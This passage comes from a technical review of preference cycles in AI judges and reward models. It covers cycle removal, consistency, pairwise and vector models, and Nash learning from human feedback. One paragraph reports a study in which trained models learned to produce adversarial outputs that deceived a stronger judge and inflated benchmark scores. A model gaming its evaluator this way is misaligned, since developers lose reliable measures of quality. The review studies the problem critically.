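Random removal (second row) also eliminates cycles, but it did no better than leaving them in, so eliminating cycles wasn't enough to improve the model. If TCR helps, it must be because of which verdicts it removes.

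The size of TCR's benefit on this benchmark is uncertain. Its lead of 1.3 points over the win-rate method is about twice the standard error, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance with five runs each. Differences of about a point can apparently arise by chance. HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher than the win-rate method, even though the two give identical rewards after rescaling unless they treat ties differently. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best match the verdicts. When the judge compares every pair, those scores are wins minus losses, divided by the number of answers, and the training algorithm's rescaling within each group turns them into the same rewards as the win rate. In a separate test with the same model and judge prompt, the win-rate method scored 50.6 instead of 51.6.

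Other results favour TCR more clearly. It beat the win rate by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of the four judge prompts tested. On the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, Qwen3-14B scored 8.06 out of 10 with TCR and 7.58 with the win rate, a difference of more than four standard deviations. The smaller Qwen3-8B also improved clearly on that measure, but not on a writing benchmark.

The MT-Bench gain is puzzlingly large, because TCR changes nothing in a group without cycles, and on RewardBench 2 this judge and prompt produced a cycle in only 6.7 per cent of groups of four answers. Cycles may have been more common in training, where all the answers came from one model and were probably closer in quality. The two methods may also have treated ties differently, in which case some of the gain would be unrelated to cycles.

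Leaving out doubtful verdicts may have a similar effect. The prompt with the fewest cycles told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was unsure. The win-rate method did best with this prompt, at 51.6 compared with 50.2 to 51.2 for the others, although the judge was less accurate with it. These differences are small enough to be chance. None of the methods compared removed hard pairs outside cycles, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

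Removing cycles also misses the errors judges are most likely to make. Judges are least reliable on answers of similar quality, which tend to be neighbours in the ranking. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, D and a judge's only error is preferring B to A, its verdicts fit the ranking B, A, C, D. They contain no cycle, so TCR would leave the error in place. TCR is better suited to catching a judge that prefers the worst answer to the best, because that preference creates cycles with its other verdicts.

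### Errors or several criteria?

Whether it makes sense to remove cycles depends on what causes them. Liu and colleagues treat them mainly as random errors. They simulated judges comparing 8 to 12 answers that had a true ranking, with the same error rate on every pair. Of the verdicts their method removed, 85 per cent were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all verdicts. This shows that the method works if cycles are errors, but it can't show that they are, because the simulations assume a true ranking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard valid preferences when the cycles are genuine.

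A judge that combines several criteria can produce genuine cycles, as can a model that mixes several rankings. Suppose three responses rank A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for brevity; and C, A, B for friendliness. A judge that picks the winner on most criteria prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and none of these verdicts is an error. Removing "C over A" leaves the ranking A, B, C but discards the information that C is shorter and friendlier than A. The mixtures of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices make this explanation plausible, although unequal noise or position bias could also account for much of their data.

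Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, tested whether judges produce fewer cycles when they consider one criterion at a time. For 100 prompts, each with its own checklist, they had Qwen3-14B compare several answers. The judge gave an overall verdict based on the whole checklist in one version and a separate verdict for each item in the other. They averaged over five judgments and both orders of the answers. Separate verdicts formed cycles less often, but cycles were still frequent when there were many answers.

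This suggests that both explanations are partly right. Combining criteria causes some cycles, and others remain when the judge considers a single item. The effect of combining criteria is less certain than it looks, because two answers often satisfy one item equally well. This produces more ties, which can't be part of a cycle.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each kind of verdict. The model trained on separate verdicts scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 44.2 for the model trained on overall verdicts. On AlpacaEval they scored almost the same, 55.4 and 55.3. The comparison favours keeping criteria separate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lost information, because the model trained on separate verdicts also concentrated on whichever checklist item it was doing worst on.

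A third model learned from a weighted sum of separate ratings. Such a sum gives every answer one number, so the rewards could not form cycles. This model scored 42.5 on Arena-Hard and 41.4 on AlpacaEval, lower than either of the others, so rewards without cycles did not guarantee a better model. Its judge rated answers one at a time instead of comparing them, which may explain the lower scores.

A developer can partly distinguish errors from genuine cycles by repeating the comparisons in both orders. Random errors should average out, while a cycle that comes from combining criteria should persist. Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so they can't be checked this way. Gupta and Kumar found few cycles to repair, and removing them did not reliably bring the AI judges' rankings closer to people's.

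### Does a more consistent judge train a better model?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both the consistency of judges and the quality of the models they helped to train. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, checked single answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, rather than comparing answers. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. The researchers asked each judge every question five times to measure how often its verdicts agreed, and measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. The trained models had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

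| Change to the judge | Agreement with itself | Accuracy | Trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | higher in 7 of 8 settings | lower in all 4 settings with gpt-oss-20b, mixed with Qwen2.5-3B | 10 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | lower in 7 of 8 settings | lower in 7 of 8 settings | 6 of 16 comparisons |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, training on ratings produced a better model than training on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate. The largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a set of research questions. The ratings' greater consistency could explain these gains, but ratings also produced fewer ties between answers. Fewer ties could explain the gains on their own, because the training algorithm learns only from differences in reward within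 a group of answers.

Another comparison is evidence against consistency as the main cause. Judges agreed with themselves most often when they gave a verdict without any explanation, but this produced the best model in only 3 of 16 cases. Giving the verdict first and an explanation afterwards produced the best model in 12. Ties for first place count twice in these totals. So a judge's self-agreement is a poor guide to how useful its verdicts are for training. The study provides little evidence about cycles or position bias between answers, because the judge never saw two answers together.

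Removing cycles does not fix consistent errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) trained models directly on a mixture of labels from a biased AI annotator and labels that stood in for human ones. The models improved on their starting point even without correction for the bias. Correction brought them much closer to an oracle model, which did best. In the summarisation and dialogue tests, however, the "human" labels came from Qwen3-1.7B, which also evaluated the results. The correction therefore recovered one language model's preferences, and people's preferences might be harder to recover.

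Training can also teach a model to exploit a judge's consistent errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial outputs, which earned high scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge by deceiving it. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, so the gains that Liu and colleagues and Zhang, Yu and colleagues report on that benchmark may overstate how much better the answers would seem to people.

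## When is it better to train without a single score?

Training without a single score makes sense when preferences contain stable cycles, because a single score per response cannot represent a cycle. It is much less clear whether such cycles are common enough to justify training this way, since the main studies either assume them or build them into their data.

### What a reward function can represent

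Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward function r captures a set of preferences if, for any two answers A and B,

$$P(A \succ B) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(A) > r(B).$$

They prove that, for a finite set of at least three answers with no exact ties, such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without cycles, each answer's number of wins can serve as both its reward and its utility.

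Checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument works for longer cycles.

The theorem concerns only order, so a reward function can capture every majority preference and still get the probabilities wrong. It also requires every pair to be ordered correctly. A single cycle among a thousand answers makes this impossible, although a reward function could still order almost every pair correctly.

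### How likely are cycles among people?

Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks all the answers strictly, so no individual has cyclic preferences. Cycles come only from pooling people who disagree, as in Condorcet's example. The researchers took three answers, which can be ranked in six ways, and drew the share of annotators holding each ranking at random. About 6 per cent of the draws produced a majority cycle. The draws were of imaginary populations, with every division of opinion equally likely, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real people produce cycles.

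They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows. In the simplest case, everyone ranks at random. Three annotators then produce a cycle among any three answers with probability 1/18. We can divide 99 answers into 33 separate triples, and the probability that at least one of them is cyclic is

$$1 - (17/18)^{33} = 0.85.$$

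Overlapping triples raise it further. Yet the expected share of cyclic triples is still only one in eighteen.

The proof also covers a less extreme case, the Luce model. Each annotator picks a favourite answer, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a random annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.60, B to C with probability 0.67, and A to C with probability 0.75. These are Bradley–Terry probabilities, so one score per answer represents the whole population perfectly. But a panel of three random annotators will by chance produce a majority cycle 3.3 per cent of the time.

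Under the Luce model, cycles come from having few annotators, not from preferences that a score can't represent. For a fixed set of answers, adding annotators removes the cycles unless some answers have equal weights, and there is no majority preference between those answers. The result is therefore weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. But real populations may not follow the Luce model, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cyclic preferences in real data.

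None of this is evidence about cycles in a single AI judge, and the low cycle rates of LLM judges don't show that labels pooled from many people are free of cycles. Developers should test for cycles in the source of their own labels, whether that is one judge or the majority preference of several people or judges.

### Reading two answers together

A pairwise preference model avoids the theorem's restriction because it never scores an answer alone. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one. The developer gives a language model a prompt and two answers, and trains it on human comparisons to predict the probability that people prefer one answer to the other.

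With enough data on every pair, a pairwise model can learn all the probabilities in a preference cycle regardless of how often each pair appears, whereas a reward model's scores depend on those frequencies. Munos and colleagues consider this a major advantage of pairwise models, but they note that with limited data a pairwise model also depends on which pairs it has seen.

The first drawback of training without a single score is the number of comparisons. To compare 64 answers with one another, a reward model scores each answer once, while a pairwise model has to compare 2,016 pairs, or 4,032 if the developer wants each pair judged in both orders.

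Both orders of a pair matter because a pairwise model can favor an answer for its position. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that shuffling the answers during training reduces this bias but leaves the output highly asymmetric. A pairwise model also gives no score for a single answer, so a company that wants to block answers below a fixed quality would have to choose reference answers and measure how often each new answer beats them.

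### A vector for each answer

Zhang and colleagues propose the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each answer separately but gives it a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the smallest version, answer i has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the model's output, so the model has no position bias of its own. It can still learn label errors caused by position bias.

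We can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing the three options evenly around a circle:

| Option | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paper | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For rock against scissors, the formula gives log-odds of 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. Scissors against paper and paper against rock also give 0.87, so each option beats the next with probability 0.70. Multiplying all the log-odds by ten would make each win almost certain.

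The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where b is 1 for every answer, so the formula becomes a_i − a_j, the difference between two scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can represent any table of log-odds for a finite set of answers, as long as swapping two answers reverses the sign.

GPM predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in all four data sets of cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Bradley–Terry models predicted 50 to 63 per cent. Any single score must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong, so a Bradley–Terry model could achieve at most 67 per cent. The test shows that GPM can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain them.

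### A policy that no other policy beats

If answers form a cycle, there is no best answer to train a language model towards. Munos and colleagues instead look for the best policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, seeks the policy π that does best against its most difficult opponent π′:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

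No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because an opponent can always copy it and win half the time. The solution guarantees a win rate of one half, so no other policy beats it on average.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability p above one half. A policy gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Its chance of winning against an opponent that always gives the same answer is

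$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}&\quad \tfrac12 + (p-\tfrac12)(c-b)\\
\text{against B:}&\quad \tfrac12 + (p-\tfrac12)(a-c)\\
\text{against C:}&\quad \tfrac12 + (p-\tfrac12)(b-a)
\end{aligned}$$

The three differences, c − b, a − c and b − a, add up to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and the opponent can win more than half the time by giving the corresponding answer. They are all zero only if a, b and c are equal, so the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. An opponent that mixes answers does no better, because its result is an average of these three.

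If the cycle isn't symmetric, the mixture is unequal. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time and the other two rates stay at 70 per cent, for example, the mixture is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect a divided population better than a reward model does. In one of their examples, 32 per cent of people prefer B to A, 34 per cent prefer A to C, and 34 per cent prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs and picks either option half the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a very slightly higher score than B or C. A model trained only to maximise the score would always give A, although people pick B over A 66 per cent of the time. The Nash solution gives A and B 34 per cent of the time each and C 32 per cent.

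The contrast is smaller in practice because developers usually penalise drift from the starting model. The fitted scores in this example are only about 0.013 for A, 0 for C and −0.013 for B. If the answers start out equally likely and the penalty's strength β is 0.1, reward training produces a model that gives A 38 per cent of the time, C 33 per cent and B 29 per cent.

Nash learning doesn't always preserve variety either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a drift penalty, if one answer beats every other, the solution gives only that answer, however large the minority that prefers something else. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth is preferred to them 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the time, so the solution always gives the fourth.

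Munos and colleagues approximate the solution by having the language model and an opponent each write an answer. In their main method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. The reward is the preference model's probability that the language model's answer is better, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Against a model trained on a reward, the best Nash-MD model won 60 per cent of the time, a version that played only against itself won 49 per cent, and one that played only against the starting model won 15 per cent. They say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, partly because the two relied on different learned models of preference.

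The results contain a cycle. The reward-trained model beat the self-play model, which beat one of the Nash-MD models, which beat the reward-trained model. But the win rates were 51.1, 50.1 and 50.1 per cent, so the cycle could easily be due to chance.

Even without cycles, maximising the win rate can differ from maximising the average reward. A large score advantage can raise the average reward a lot, but it can't raise the chance of winning a comparison above 1. A developer who prefers to maximise the win rate for this reason can calculate the win probabilities from an ordinary reward model's scores. The choice of objective is therefore separate from the choice between a single score and a pairwise model.

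### Splitting preferences into a score and a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine a single score with GPM's vectors. Their model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), sets the log-odds to

$$s(i,j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{v_i^{\top} W v_j}_{\text{cyclic}},$$

where r is a score, v is a vector of length 1, and W is an antisymmetric matrix. One language model reads each answer and produces both r and v, so the cost is close to that of a reward model.

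The idea comes from a theorem about games. Take each answer's average log-odds against all the answers, including zero against itself, and call this its score. The differences between scores are the transitive part, and whatever is left over is the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with log-odds of 1.5:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
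| A over B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The scores are 1, 0 and −1. The last column forms a cycle, but the preferences don't, because A beats B and C, and B beats C. They even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A cyclic part can therefore improve the fit only because the Bradley–Terry formula gets some probabilities wrong.

Huang and colleagues added the separate score because a small GPM can't represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every member of it. In the two-number version, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it on the circle. Rock, paper and scissors are spread around the whole circle, so no answer can beat all three. With four numbers per answer, GPM can represent this case. The researchers argue that, for any fixed vector length, some cycle will still be impossible to represent alongside an answer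 that beats all its members. But their proof fixes the members' vectors in advance, and a model could learn different ones in training.

They tested both models on data built from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they chose three answers so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. They labelled each pair by the quality that produced the cycle, then added a fourth answer that beat the other three on all of these qualities. HRC and a four-number GPM first learned to recognise the fourth answer, which raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, and then learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle.

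The researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, as Zhang and colleagues did in their test. A person or judge who weighed all the qualities the same way each time might rank the same answers without a cycle.

### Do the benchmark gains come from cycles?

Huang and colleagues also trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the better of two vector sizes for GPM and HRC.

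| Base model and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

HRC scores highest in every row, about one point above the better of the other two. GPM's advantage over Bradley–Terry is smaller than earlier results suggested. Zhang and colleagues reported a 7.4-point lead for Gemma 2B on RewardBench, but their Bradley–Terry model scored 74.85, about five points below the one Huang and colleagues trained.

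These gains are weak evidence that cycles matter. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, and RewardBench 2 tests whether it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right on both. The extra vectors may help by making training easier, or by acting as a second score.

There is direct evidence that the cyclic part can contain a second score. It contains an overall ranking unless the answers' vectors average to zero. In one trained HRC model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half the length of a single vector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may have captured some transitive preferences.

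Differences of about a point may also be partly chance. When the researchers removed one of three design features at a time, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 usually fell, but it rose in 3 of 12 cases, by up to 0.58 points. They also cite HRC's lead on questions with several equally good answers. For Llama, HRC scored 74.51 per cent against 73.53. These percentages imply that there were 102 such questions, in which case the lead is one question.

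The results are similar for language models trained with these methods. Zhang and colleagues compared GPM with Bradley–Terry in four training set-ups and found that GPM mainly made answers longer. After three rounds, GPM led to a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four set-ups, but a lower one in all four once the benchmark corrected for length. In one set-up, the raw win rate was 45.6 per cent with GPM and 42.1 with Bradley–Terry, while the corrected rates were 36.1 and 40.0.

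HRC did better on the corrected measure. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, it reached 44.75 per cent, compared with 40.25 for GPM and 40.08 for Bradley–Terry. With models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were closer, at 41.90 for HRC, 41.14 for GPM and 40.56 for Bradley–Terry.

But the training schedule behind HRC's best results gives the cyclic part little weight. The first round doubles the transitive part and leaves out the cyclic part. By the third round, the transitive part has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part 0.42. With the Gemma-based models, HRC was already three points ahead of Bradley–Terry after the first round, so the cyclic part can't have directly produced that lead. The reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, scored 38.66 per cent with the Llama-based model, lower than the 40.62 per cent from equal weights throughout.

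### When the extra cost is worth paying

For one capable AI judge, a single score loses very little. *Voting with the Graph* found that GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0 per cent of prompts with four answers. When four answers contain a cycle, reversing one of the six verdicts is always enough to produce a ranking. Ties aside, the right scores could therefore match more than 99 per cent of GPT-5.2's verdicts. The loss may be larger in training, where answers tend to be closer in quality, but position bias and mistakes probably still matter more.

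Comparing answers directly can be useful even when a judge's preferences contain no cycles, because the comparison may reveal differences that don't appear in its separate ratings. A developer can still train a reward model on labels from these comparisons. Kirin's networks gained little, if anything, from receiving two replies' activations together.

The case for a pairwise model or GPM is stronger if the same cycle persists when the comparisons are repeated with the responses in both orders and with enough annotators to rule out chance. The developer should then check that the new model predicts held-out comparisons from those cycles better than a reward model does. Higher accuracy on a benchmark without cycles can't show this.

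Even when a population's preferences really do form a cycle, a separate score for each group can work better than a mixture of answers. If the population divides equally between Condorcet's three rankings, the Nash solution gives each person their favourite answer a third of the time. If the user's group were known, a model could use that group's score to give them their favourite every time.
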